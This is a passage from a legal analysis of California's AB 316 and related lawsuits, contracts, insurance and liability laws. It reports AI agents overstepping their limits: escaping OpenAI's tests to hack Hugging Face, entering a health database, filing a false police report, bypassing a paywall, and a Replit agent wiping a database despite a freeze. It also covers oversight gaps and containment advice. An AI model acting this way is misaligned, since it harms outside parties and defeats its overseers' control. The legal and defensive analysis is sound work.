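LASST accuses OpenAI of violating the CDAFA by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's computers or causing access to them, taking data, and introducing a "computer contaminant". But only the owner or lessee of the computers or data can bring a civil suit under that law. LASST therefore sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows claims over business practices that violate another law. A private plaintiff can sue under it only after losing its own money or property. LASST says its loss was dozens of hours of staff time, diverted from other projects to explain the break-in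 to regulators, advocacy groups and the public.

That is a plausible basis for suing. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted that an organization loses money or property when it diverts staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission. Time spent preparing the lawsuit does not count. OpenAI could argue that telling the public about AI incidents is LASST's normal work and therefore no loss. LASST would answer that its staff would otherwise have done other work.

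LASST cites section 1714.46 and argues that OpenAI both developed and deployed the AI that did the damage and "is thus responsible". Two problems could prevent this argument from leading to a judgment against OpenAI.

One issue is that the statute refers to a harm "to the plaintiff", but the agents harmed Hugging Face, which is not part of the suit. LASST's own harm is the staff time, so those hours must both give it the right to sue and make the ban apply. OpenAI could argue that the agents did not cause LASST to give any briefings. However, the statute requires only an allegation that the AI caused the harm, and a judge who accepts the hours as a real injury from the break-in would probably also accept them as harm under the statute.

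The word "knowingly" is the other, much more serious problem. Section 1714.46 stops OpenAI from arguing that the agents are to blame instead of the company, but it does not stop OpenAI from arguing that nobody there knew about the attack until Hugging Face told them. LASST has the burden of proving that OpenAI knew, and the complaint's inference, introduced by "thus", does not address this.

LASST's best answer is the timeline. LASST alleges that agents had reached the internet by 26 May. OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline on 5 July and restarted the tests on 7 July, and the main attack came on 10 and 11 July. A judge might find that people at OpenAI knowingly caused unauthorized access if they realized in early July that their agents were breaking into outside systems and restarted the tests anyway. If they saw only a broken internal tool, they were careless at most.

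LASST also relies on text the agents generated. It cites a report by METR, a research nonprofit that studied the incident, which states that some agents' reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". Another agent called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking". If human employees had written those words, a court could often treat their knowledge as OpenAI's. California has no such rule for software. Gervais and Nay propose attributing an AI's apparently intentional conduct to the people behind it, which might fill the gap, but section 1714.46 does not adopt their proposal. For now, the agents' words are more useful as evidence of what OpenAI would have found if it had been monitoring them.

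LASST is asking for an injunction rather than damages. The injunction would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorization, including through AI agents. If OpenAI did not know about the July attack, the injunction would not have prohibited it, and it might not prohibit the next one. An order to monitor agents during tests would address the problem more directly. LASST could still get one, because it also asked for any other relief the court thinks proper.

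OpenAI called the break-in "a serious incident" but said that the suit was "completely without merit". It didn't say in that statement which defenses it will use. It could win by challenging LASST's right to sue or by arguing lack of knowledge, without mentioning the agents' autonomy. The judge would then have no reason to interpret section 1714.46.

### Public Citizen and the five developers

In November 2026 four advocacy groups, including the consumer organization Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same court. Their lawyers include LASST and the law firm Gerstein Harrow, which had worked together on the September suit. The plaintiffs again use the Unfair Competition Law but want much more. Mills describes their goal as a court-ordered freeze on training and deploying AI models.

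Their pleading, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, emphasizes the AI agents' autonomy from the first page. The plaintiffs describe agents "acting without human control" that tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. They add that AI companies were reportedly investigating thousands of autonomous attacks and similar events.

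AB 316 prevents the defendants from using as a defense any argument that the plaintiffs have conceded that no human was in control. The plaintiffs can still cite the lack of control in their accusations. They allege that the companies know their systems do not consistently behave as intended, know that no reliable method of control exists, and continue anyway. On this account, releasing or testing an uncontrollable system is the wrong, so each new example of autonomy strengthens the case.

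The plaintiffs cite the companies' own warnings to argue that the harm was foreseeable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Anthropic also told investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. After such statements, a developer would struggle to convince a jury that nobody could have imagined its AI doing harm. But a warning about biological weapons does not show that anyone should have expected an agent to bypass a paywall. The complaint also mentions warnings about AI-driven cyberattacks, which are much closer to what happened.

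The ban is a poor fit for this suit because it concerns harm that a defendant's own AI has allegedly caused to the plaintiff, while the suit is mainly about harm that five companies' systems might cause to everyone. The four incidents on the complaint's first page involve models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The ban could apply to the other three defendants only if the plaintiffs identified a system of theirs that had already injured the plaintiffs. A company trying to defeat a request to freeze its work would also avoid the autonomy defense, because it would be telling the judge that it cannot control its product.

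The five companies have stronger arguments. They could say that advocacy groups spent money on advocacy and lost nothing, that the events so far do not justify halting an industry, and that such a decision belongs to the Legislature. The saving clause would allow any of these arguments, and none depends on how the companies' AI behaves.

### The attorney general's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, also in San Francisco. He alleges a public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares) and violations of the Unfair Competition Law. Mills reports that this appears to be the first time a US state has brought a nuisance claim over what AI agents did during internal testing.

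California Attorney General Bonta takes the opposite approach to Public Citizen. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and often behaved unpredictably, yet removed their safeguards for testing and put them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. In *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*, Lansing (2026) interprets this argument as an attack on a story that lets the company disclaim responsibility.

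The Legislature expected plaintiffs to argue this way, by tracing the harm to what people did. Bonta can also use this argument under either reading of section 1714.46. Under the narrow reading, OpenAI could still argue that the agents' conduct was a superseding cause, an extraordinary event that relieved the company of responsibility. But OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to Bonta, and it was testing these agents' ability to carry them out. A break-in is among the most predictable accidents that such a test could produce, so the superseding-cause argument would probably fail on the facts even if the statute allowed it.

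Bonta's nuisance claim also avoids LASST's main difficulty. A nuisance can result from carelessness, so he does not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack as it happened. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face. That is a reasonable answer to LASST, but Bonta cites it as evidence of "alarming gaps" in monitoring. He also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" earlier signs that its agents had escaped. Showing that OpenAI missed those signs may be enough for his claim, whereas LASST would need to show something close to ignoring them to prove a knowing violation.

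Bonta will have difficulty proving that the nuisance was public. California law requires it to affect a whole community or a considerable number of people, and OpenAI can describe the break-in as a dispute between two companies. Bonta argues that the danger extends to any computer connected to the internet. He points to the later incidents and to OpenAI's admission to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. California courts have accepted ambitious nuisance claims before. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Co.* (2017), an appeals court upheld the liability of companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes decades earlier, because they had known that it was dangerous. OpenAI could reply that lead paint was still on the walls of thousands of houses, while the danger from a badly designed test ends when the company fixes it.

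The Unfair Competition Law claim has a different weakness. MLex (2026) reports that some observers think consumer protection law is a poor fit for accidents in internal tests of products that nobody could buy. Bonta partly avoids this problem by alleging that OpenAI misled customers and the public about how carefully it tested its models. People made those statements, so OpenAI could not blame the statements on the agents' autonomy even without AB 316.

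The words "to the plaintiff" make it uncertain whether the ban covers suits by public prosecutors. They fit the nuisance claim well, since a public nuisance is by definition a harm to the public. They fit the claim for civil penalties over misleading statements less well, but the AI did not write those statements anyway. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, so the total will depend heavily on how the court counts violations.

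A plaintiff can benefit from section 1714.46 without citing it in the complaint. If OpenAI argued that its agents were to blame, Bonta could invoke the section in a challenge to the company's answer or in a motion before trial.

So far OpenAI has made a different argument. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. On the day Bonta sued, the company announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing. The monitoring may help OpenAI argue that a court order is unnecessary. The comparison with other labs is riskier. Section 1714.46 permits evidence that the whole industry has the same problem, and that evidence can support a claim of reasonable care. But if every major lab had identified the problem before July, OpenAI will find it hard to convince a court that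 the attack was unforeseeable.

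## What developers and deployers are advised to do

Lawyers have given a lot of advice about Section 1714.46, mostly on vendor contracts and record-keeping, though the section itself contains no instructions on how to build or run an AI system. Other firms wrote about controlling AI agents after the summer's break-ins. Nearly all of this advice was already sensible before 2026, and Baker Botts comes close to saying so when it tells in-house lawyers that the practical response to AB 316 is the same work that supports AI governance in general.

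### Making the vendor pay

In National Law Review's *New California AI Laws Taking Effect in 2026* (2025), the law firm Bradley suggests that companies consider how their agreements allocate liability now that nobody can raise the autonomy defense. Baker Botts lists warranties, indemnities and limits on liability as contract terms to review.

Here is an invented claim that involves all three. A meal-delivery company answers customers' questions with a chatbot that runs on another company's model. A customer asks whether a curry contains peanuts, the chatbot says no, and she spends a month in the hospital. The delivery company had never compared the chatbot's answers with its own recipes. She sues the company, which cannot use the defense that the chatbot made up the answer on its own. The jury awards her $600,000 for medical bills and lost earnings and $300,000 for pain.

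The delivery company then turns to its contract with the model vendor, which has these terms:

- **Warranty:** a promise about the product. The vendor promised that the model would answer only from documents the delivery company supplied.
- **Indemnity:** a promise to cover somebody else's losses. The vendor agreed to pay for any customer's claim that resulted from a wrong answer.
- **Liability cap:** the most the vendor will pay under the contract. Here it is one year's fees, or $100,000.

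Because of the cap, the vendor pays only $100,000 of the $900,000, and the delivery company pays the other $800,000. Suing for breach of warranty doesn't help, because the same cap applies. A cap of five years' fees would reduce the delivery company's cost to $400,000. If the contract exempted the indemnity from the cap, the vendor would owe the whole $900,000, and the delivery company would pay nothing as long as the vendor had the money.

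The cap does not bind the customer, who never signed the contract. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, a law firm's guide to liability for AI agents, says that contracts between a business and its vendor do not bind consumers or regulators. If she also sued the vendor and the jury assigned it 40 percent of the fault, she could collect up to $720,000 from it, covering all her economic damages and 40 percent of her damages for pain. If she instead collected the economic damages from the delivery company, the vendor's share of them would be $240,000, but the delivery company could recover only $100,000 of that from the vendor if the cap covers every claim between the two companies.

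Section 1714.46 also applies if the delivery company sues the vendor, because the vendor would then be a defendant that developed the AI. But the vendor could get much the same protection from a contract clause that excludes "unexpected autonomous behavior" from the indemnity. The section restricts defenses and does not mention contracts, so a court would probably enforce that clause between two businesses. In *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Agent Escape and Attempted Intrusion of Hugging Face*, the law firm Vorys advises companies to agree expressly on who bears the risk of such behavior. *AI Running Wild* (Romano, 2026) suggests that contracts also address whether an agent may touch outside systems and who is responsible if it exceeds its authorized scope.

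Frankfurt Kurnit expects vendors to make human review a condition of the agreement. A deployer should be wary of agreeing to this without the staff to do the review. If the delivery company had promised that a person would check every answer about allergies, and nobody did, the vendor could claim a breach of contract. The customer could also use the promise as evidence that the company knew the answers needed checking.

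### Why a deployer with little insight is exposed

The ban covers even a deployer that knows little about how the model works, but it is only a small part of that deployer's problem. The customer knows the delivery company and may never have heard of the vendor, so she will probably sue the delivery company first. The company may need the vendor's test results to show that it chose the model carefully, and it may have to fight for them in court unless its contract entitles it to them.

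The delivery company can win without explaining how the model works internally. If it had tested the model on a few hundred allergy questions before launch, or answered all such questions from a table of ingredients, a jury that found those precautions reasonable would find for the company. Baker Botts's advice to ask whether the vendor documents its system's behavior is therefore good, but it would have been equally good in 2025, when an autonomy defense would probably have failed anyway.

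### Records and who gets to use them

Baker Botts lists four kinds of record that many organizations do not currently keep. Each supports a defense that section 1714.46 leaves open, and each can also help the plaintiff:

| Record | Defense it supports | How it can hurt the company |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Reasonable care; the harm was not foreseeable | A failed test shows that the company knew of the risk. |
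| Monitoring logs | Causation; the fault of a user or hacker | Unanswered alerts suggest that nobody was watching. |
| Evidence of human review | Reasonable care | Approvals a few seconds apart suggest that the reviewer read nothing. |
| Update history | Causation; the fault of whoever altered the model | A change made the day before an accident may point to its cause. |

Plaintiffs can obtain most of these records through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. Suppose the delivery company tested 200 allergy questions and the chatbot got three wrong. At that rate, 10,000 such questions a month would produce about 150 wrong answers. The test would be the customer's best evidence if the company launched the chatbot anyway, but if the company responded by adding the ingredient table, it could use the same test to show that it was careful to find and fix the problem.

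It would be a mistake for a company to skip testing to protect itself, because a jury can treat the missing test as the carelessness itself. If a company makes repairs after an accident, Section 1151 of the California Evidence Code generally keeps a plaintiff from using them to prove negligence, although that protection does not extend to strict product liability.

Vorys notes that running a test with intentionally reduced safeguards may increase a company's exposure by showing that it was aware of the risks. Recording the decision to relax a safeguard is therefore risky, but without a record the company would have a harder time defending that decision. A record of the reasons, the substitute precautions and the person who approved the test would at least help it respond.

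Logs can be unusually strong evidence at trial. Quinn Emanuel's *Emerging AI Legal Risks* (2026), a law firm's survey, observes that logs made at the time are hard to fabricate and avoid disputes over witnesses' credibility. The firm was writing about stolen trade secrets, but the same reasoning applies to a deleted database. The firm also warns that the AI platform may hold the best evidence and may delete it. A deployer therefore needs a contractual right to its logs, since it may have to prove that a hacker or a user caused the harm.

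### Limits on agents

The advice about agents mostly responds to the break-in at Hugging Face. Three firms that wrote about it, Vorys, Romano Law and Lowenstein Sandler, do not tie their recommendations to AB 316. Romano recommends "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. Lowenstein Sandler sets out a longer program:

- List every agent in operation, along with its credentials and the tools it can use.
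- Check that the logs can reconstruct what an agent did and distinguish its actions from those of employees.
- Test the "kill switch" that stops an agent, instead of assuming that it works.
- Rehearse an incident in which the company does not yet know that its own agent is responsible.
- Review agents' permissions regularly, and not only when they are first put to work.

AB 316 does not require these steps, but a company that skips them will have less evidence to show a jury that it took reasonable care.

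Blocking an AI agent's access is also a stronger precaution than telling it not to act. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1106 (Cabaldon)* (2026), a staff analysis of a bill on agentic AI, describes how an agent from the coding company Replit wiped a live database in 2025 that held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The user, Jason Lemkin, had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. But the agent could still change the database, so the freeze depended on the agent following instructions. A plaintiff could argue that a reasonable company would have blocked write access during the freeze.

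An approval step built into the software, which blocks any mass deletion until a person confirms it, is a better precaution than a kill switch against fast, irreversible actions. PocketOS's database disappeared in about nine seconds, so a kill switch would have done little to help. A kill switch suits slower failures, such as an agent that spends a weekend probing other companies' servers.

Frankfurt Kurnit expects the standard of care to change quickly. Running a fairly autonomous agent with little supervision may look reasonable now but negligent once better practices are common. Evidence that a company followed 2026 customs may therefore help it less if it is still running the same system unchanged in 2029.

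### Insurance against AI claims

A company that cannot pass a loss to its vendor may try to recover it from an insurer. Until recently, ordinary policies often covered harm involving AI because they did not mention AI, which insurance lawyers call "silent AI". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares this to early hacking losses, which insurers covered for years without having priced the risk.

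In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors and officers, professional errors, and people who manage benefit plans. Then, in January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard forms that most American insurers use for general liability, offered them three optional exclusions. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), they differ in scope:

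| ISO form | What it excludes if it arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under the part of the policy for products and completed work |

The delivery company's coverage for the peanut claim could depend on which form its insurer attached. CG 40 48 would leave the claim covered, since the customer suffered a bodily injury. CG 40 47 would probably exclude it, because California courts usually read "arising out of" in an insurance policy to require only a slight causal connection, and the customer ate the curry because of the chatbot's answer. Section 1714.46 stops the company from blaming the chatbot, but it does not stop the insurer from doing so. The customer also has reason to plead carefully,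 because alleging that AI caused her injury brings the ban into play but may also give the insurer a reason not to pay her.

The exclusions cover fewer kinds of AI than the ban does. They define generative AI as a trained model with the "ability to create content or responses", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from the Big "I", an insurance agents' association. An older system that only predicts electricity demand counts as AI under section 1714.46 but might not count as generative AI under the policy.

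It is hard to tell how many companies have lost coverage. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed by April to use the ISO forms or their own versions. A review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by midyear, but an insurer with permission to use an exclusion need not attach it to every policy. In July, an executive at ISO's parent company, Verisk, who had helped write the forms did not know how many insurers were adopting them. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described most insurers as still silent on AI.

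Replacement coverage is scarce. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) found no substitute from an "admitted" (state-licensed) insurer. Erin Kenneally said in an interview for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that most companies have not bought AI-specific policies. Her company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, so she has a commercial interest in the subject. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, told Insurance Journal that some insurers may cover AI for an extra premium instead of excluding it.

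Existing insurance policies may still help. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026), a law firm's commentary, suggests looking to cyber or property insurance if an AI failure interrupts a business, and Fenwick's *The End of Silent AI* notes that technology-errors policies could cover liability for faulty software. Vorys advises companies to look for gaps between their policies. That is sound advice regardless of AB 316, because insurers worry that they have little history from which to price AI losses and that one faulty system can produce thousands of identical claims.

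### Employers and public agencies

Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's warning to employers about discriminatory AI tools would have applied equally before AB 316. Regulations that took effect on 1 October 2025, three months before the ban, treat decisions made through automated hiring systems as the employer's own, according to California Employment Law Report's *Friday's Five* (2025). Those regulations mostly restated existing law, according to Orrick's *California's New AI Employment Rules* (2025), but they added a duty to keep data from such systems for four years.

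The advice to employers stems more from these regulations than from AB 316. Barnes & Thornburg recommends that employers document bias testing and meaningful human oversight. Hanson Bridgett (2026) recommends auditing every AI tool used in hiring, promotion or dismissal and reviewing what vendors promise about bias. Vendors may also be defendants. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let applicants pursue discrimination claims against a vendor of screening software, on the theory that the vendor acted as the employers' agent.

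Hale (2026) reports in *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* that Governor Newsom has since signed the act, which forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when disciplining or firing a worker. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) explain in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that an employer relying primarily on such a system must have a human corroborate its output and must notify the worker. Unlike section 1714.46, the act makes human review a legal duty.

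Public agencies keep their immunities under AB 316, but these protect them less than it might seem. The California Supreme Court has explained that agencies are generally liable for their employees' torts to the same extent as private employers. If a county caseworker carelessly accepts an AI's false report, the county may have to pay. PublicCEO's *As Liability Costs Climb, New Data Show California's Local Budgets at Risk* (2026) reports that many agencies also cannot buy enough affordable liability insurance, so they keep the risk themselves or share it in a pool with other agencies. Many pools buy extra coverage, and an AI exclusion in that coverage could still affect their member agencies.

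Agencies therefore have good reason to know which AI systems they run. State law already requires an annual inventory of high-risk automated systems, and committee amendments to SB 1106 in July 2026 proposed adding the state's use of agentic AI to it.

### Whether companies have changed their conduct

The Children's Advocacy Institute predicted that AB 316 would make companies more careful, but nobody appears to have published evidence that any company changed its testing, contracts or products because of it.

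The publicly known changes have other explanations. OpenAI strengthened its containment and monitoring after its models broke into Hugging Face, and it accepted that this might slow its research. The California State Association of Counties' *GFA Policy Committee Meeting Packet* (2026) reports that many California counties have adopted policies on responsible AI, but it does not credit AB 316 for them. Comparing vendor contracts signed before and after January 2026 might reveal an effect of the law, but companies rarely publish those contracts.

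## How other laws place the cost of harm by AI

If the developer and deployer both took reasonable care, AB 316 usually leaves the loss with the victim. Some other laws and bills would make the developer pay anyway, and one group of scholars has proposed letting victims sue an entity that the AI runs.

These laws are easier to compare when applied to the same facts. In the earlier example, a warehouse agent used an email account its developer had carelessly given it to pose as a neighbor and have the utility cut off her power. In this version, the agent needs the account to arrange deliveries, the developer has tested the agent thoroughly, and the warehouse operator checks its work every day. The agent still sends the email. The neighbor's basement floods, she falls on the dark stairs, and her repairs and medical bills come to $150,000.

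| Law or bill | Who pays the neighbor? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California, AB 316 | Nobody, unless a court treats the agent as a product | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The developer, if the agent is defective | Applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026 |
| New York, A8833 | The developer of a very large model, if the operator could not have anticipated the email | In committee in January 2026 |
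| Rhode Island, H8052 | The developer | In committee in April 2026 |
| Federal AI LEAD Act | The developer, if the agent is unreasonably dangerous | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 |
| Colorado's 2026 law | No effect, because the rule covers only discrimination | Enacted |
| Texas's AI act | No effect, because nobody intended the harm | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California, SB 813 | No effect, except that the jury may hear about a safety audit | Signed 9 September 2026 |

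### The EU Product Liability Directive

EU Directive 2024/2853 makes software a product, whether it is installed in a machine or runs on the developer's servers. The main exception is free, open-source software supplied outside a business. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write these rules into their own law. California's trial courts are still divided on whether software is a product.

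The neighbor would have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after the sale. An agent that impersonates strangers would probably count as defective.

She may not be able to show what went wrong inside the model, so the directive lets a court order the developer to disclose what it knows, with protection for trade secrets, once she has made her claim plausible. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the agent was defective. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, she needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely for the court to presume it. The developer can rebut either presumption.

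That last rule would add little in California, where a civil plaintiff already only has to show that her version of events is more likely true than not. It matters more in countries such as Germany, where judges normally require something closer to certainty.

The developer's best defense is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That would be hard to prove for an agent that deceives people, since researchers have described such behavior for years. EU countries may also abolish this defense.

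The directive covers fewer losses than AB 316. It entitles people to compensation for injuries, including medically recognized psychological harm, and for damage to private property and data. The grocer's fish and the rental firm's bookings were business property, so neither business could recover for them. The warehouse operator would not be liable under the directive unless it had substantially modified the agent. The European Commission withdrew a companion proposal on negligence claims in 2025, so each country's own law governs suits against careless operators.

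### New York and Rhode Island

Two state bills would make an AI's developer liable for injuries the AI causes if an adult of sound mind who did the same thing would have committed negligence, an intentional tort or a crime. The developer would be liable no matter how careful it had been. Both bills exclude defamation.

The New York and Rhode Island bills would cover different developers. The New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), bill A8833, would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million, and only when the injured person was not using the model. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), bill H8052, has neither limit. It would count anyone who trains or fine-tunes a model as a developer, so the bill would cover small companies as well as the leading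 labs.

A person who impersonated a homeowner to get her power cut off would probably have committed a crime, and would at least have been negligent toward her. If the wrong requires intent, both bills would presume that the AI had the state of mind a person acting the same way would have had. They also provide that it "shall not be a defense" that AI systems cannot have mental states. AB 316 contains the same kind of ban, but in these bills it supports a new right to sue.

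The bills would also make proximate cause easier to prove. In California, the neighbor has to connect her flooded basement to somebody's carelessness with an email account. Under these bills, she would have to connect it to the agent cutting off the house's electricity, and damage to the house is a foreseeable result of that.

In New York, the developer would escape strict liability if the user, or a company that had modified the model, could reasonably have anticipated the AI's conduct. In Rhode Island, it would escape only if one of them had intended the conduct or negligently caused it. Suppose the warehouse operator had read about deceptive agents and taken sensible precautions. Under New York's wording, the operator could arguably have anticipated the email, so the developer would not be strictly liable. The neighbor would then recover nothing, because the operator was not negligent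 either. As agents' misbehavior became better known, users could anticipate more of it, and more victims could be left without compensation. Under Rhode Island's wording, the developer would not escape strict liability in this case, because the operator neither intended the email nor negligently caused it.

Both bills would excuse a developer that proved its model had met the standard of care for humans who do the same job. Both would also excuse a "capabilities failure", in which the AI does worse than its user expected but a human would not have been at fault for the same result, such as when a diagnostic tool misses a tumor that few doctors would have seen. Neither defense would help here, because a careful human energy manager would not impersonate the neighbors.

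In New York, these defenses would defeat only the new strict liability claim. Rhode Island's bill makes them "absolute" and extends them to claims under existing law. A developer that had skipped its safety tests could therefore defeat an ordinary negligence suit by showing that its AI had performed as well as a careful human. The bill is meant to help injured people, but this would take away a claim they have now. The bill also refers repeatedly to a "covered model" without defining the term, which appears to be left over from a narrower draft.

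When sponsors introduced an earlier version of the bill, Senator Victoria Gu said it was about an AI that does something harmful "that the user never intended" (What's Up Newp, 2025). The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) objected that a model's original developer has "little to no visibility or control" over its use. The bill partly addresses this objection, since the developer would not pay for harm caused by careless or malicious users. The developer would pay only for harm that users' reasonable care did not prevent, and a large developer can insure against that more easily than the person harmed can. The objection is stronger for a small company that fine-tunes one model and sells it cheaply.

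Neither bill has advanced far. BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025) lists the New York bill's latest step as a referral to an Assembly committee on 7 January 2026, and the New York State Assembly's *A08833 Summary* shows no companion bill in the state Senate. In Rhode Island, the House Judiciary Committee received letters for and against H8052 in March 2026, but FastDemocracy's *HB 8052* (2026) had recorded no votes by April.

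### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim against their developers. A plaintiff could win by proving careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken express warranty. She could also win, without proving carelessness, by showing that the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous.

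A deployer would be liable as a developer mainly if it had substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it, so the warehouse operator would owe nothing under the act. States could keep stronger protections, and AB 316 would probably count as one. A Senate bill to apply product liability standards to AI was still a proposal in February 2026, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026).

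### Colorado and Texas

Colorado replaced its broad AI Act in 2026 with a law that includes the kind of rule TechNet found missing from AB 316, one that divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, the rule applies to suits under the state's antidiscrimination law over important decisions that an automated system materially influenced.

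The jury still sets the percentages of fault under this rule, as it does in California. Even if Colorado extended the rule to every kind of claim, it would still not help the neighbor, because the rule only divides fault and no one is at fault when everyone was careful.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on the same day as AB 316, bases liability mostly on intent. For example, it prohibits developing or deploying an AI with the intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. An unequal effect on one group is not enough by itself to prove intent to discriminate. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and a company first gets 60 days to fix a violation.

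Nobody intended the agent to impersonate anyone, so the act would not apply to the neighbor's case. She would have to rely on ordinary Texas tort law, and the developer could still try the autonomy defense.

### What became of SB 813's legal protection

An early version of SB 813, a California bill by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have protected developers more than negligence law does. Under that March 2025 version, private organizations approved by the attorney general would have certified AI models. Certification would have been a complete defense to claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct.

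The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), called this "near total immunity" and noted that it also covered deployers. In the staff's example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts cars that use it on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. Her family could not have recovered damages from the company or the developer. Staff also warned that certifiers competing for customers would have a reason to lower their standards. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

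McNerney agreed in April 2025 to replace the defense with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. Plaintiffs could have overcome the presumption with contrary evidence, and it would not have protected deployers. He later rewrote the bill around a state commission on AI standards, but the commission was eventually dropped too. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a record of the bill's versions, shows that the rewrite removed the presumption.

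SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, contains one sentence about evidence in suits over harm from a defendant's "development, modification, or use" of AI (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). AB 316 uses nearly the same three terms. Under SB 813, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

The developer in the neighbor's case could therefore tell the jury about its audit, though it could probably have done so anyway. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued in 2025 that a company could already point to its compliance with good safety standards. The new sentence mainly makes it harder for a judge to exclude an audit as irrelevant. The sentence refers to the audit regardless of its result, so the neighbor could also use an audit that found problems.

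The audits are voluntary, and the state has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for recognizing organizations as expert auditors, so the sentence may have little practical effect for another year or more.

### An AI-run company that can be sued

All of these rules place the cost on people or on companies that people run. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that this will not be enough once agents work for long periods with little supervision. It proposes an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. The A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. A digital certificate would mark each of its official acts.

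The A-corp proposal opens with a story about the problem it is meant to solve. In 2030 a man lets an AI improve his internet connection. It makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents based on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives because his home network has been using a defense contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody will claim the one that approved the connection. If the agents had worked for an A-corp, its certificate would lead to a human owner, who could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

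The A-corp is also meant to deter the AIs themselves. Whatever an agent is trying to achieve, it needs money and computing power. An A-corp that pays damages has less of both, so the AIs running it have a reason to take precautions even if obeying the law is not one of their goals. A-corps that manage their agents badly would eventually run out of money. Arbel and colleagues stress that none of this requires an AI to be conscious.

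If an A-corp ran the warehouse agent, the neighbor could sue it for impersonating her and collect from its assets, even though every human involved had been careful. But if it had only $20,000, she could not recover the other $130,000 of her loss. An owner might keep its assets low for that reason, so a legislature would need to require insurance or minimum capital. Michael Duffy has raised a similar concern about legal personhood for AI.

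The certificate is a weak way to trace fraud. A bank can refuse a loan application that lacks one, but an agent posing as the neighbor is unlikely to sign its email as an A-corp. Under the proposal, anything an agent does without the certificate doesn't legally count as the A-corp's act. To cover this case, the law would have to hold an A-corp responsible for everything its agents do, certified or not, and someone would again have to work out whose agent sent the email.

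Deterrence also works only on AIs with lasting goals, because an agent that finishes its job and shuts down before the lawsuit begins has nothing to lose. Arbel and colleagues discuss other objections, including that an AI might behave well only until it was powerful enough to stop doing so, and that AI-run companies might gradually take power away from people.

A-corps would also weaken AB 316 unless the Legislature amended it. The saving clause lets a defendant present evidence of the fault of any other "person or entity", and an A-corp would be an entity. A developer could ask the jury to assign 80 percent of the fault to the A-corp that ran its model. If the jury agreed, the developer would owe only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering, and the victim would have to collect the rest from the A-corp.

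### The executive order of December 2025

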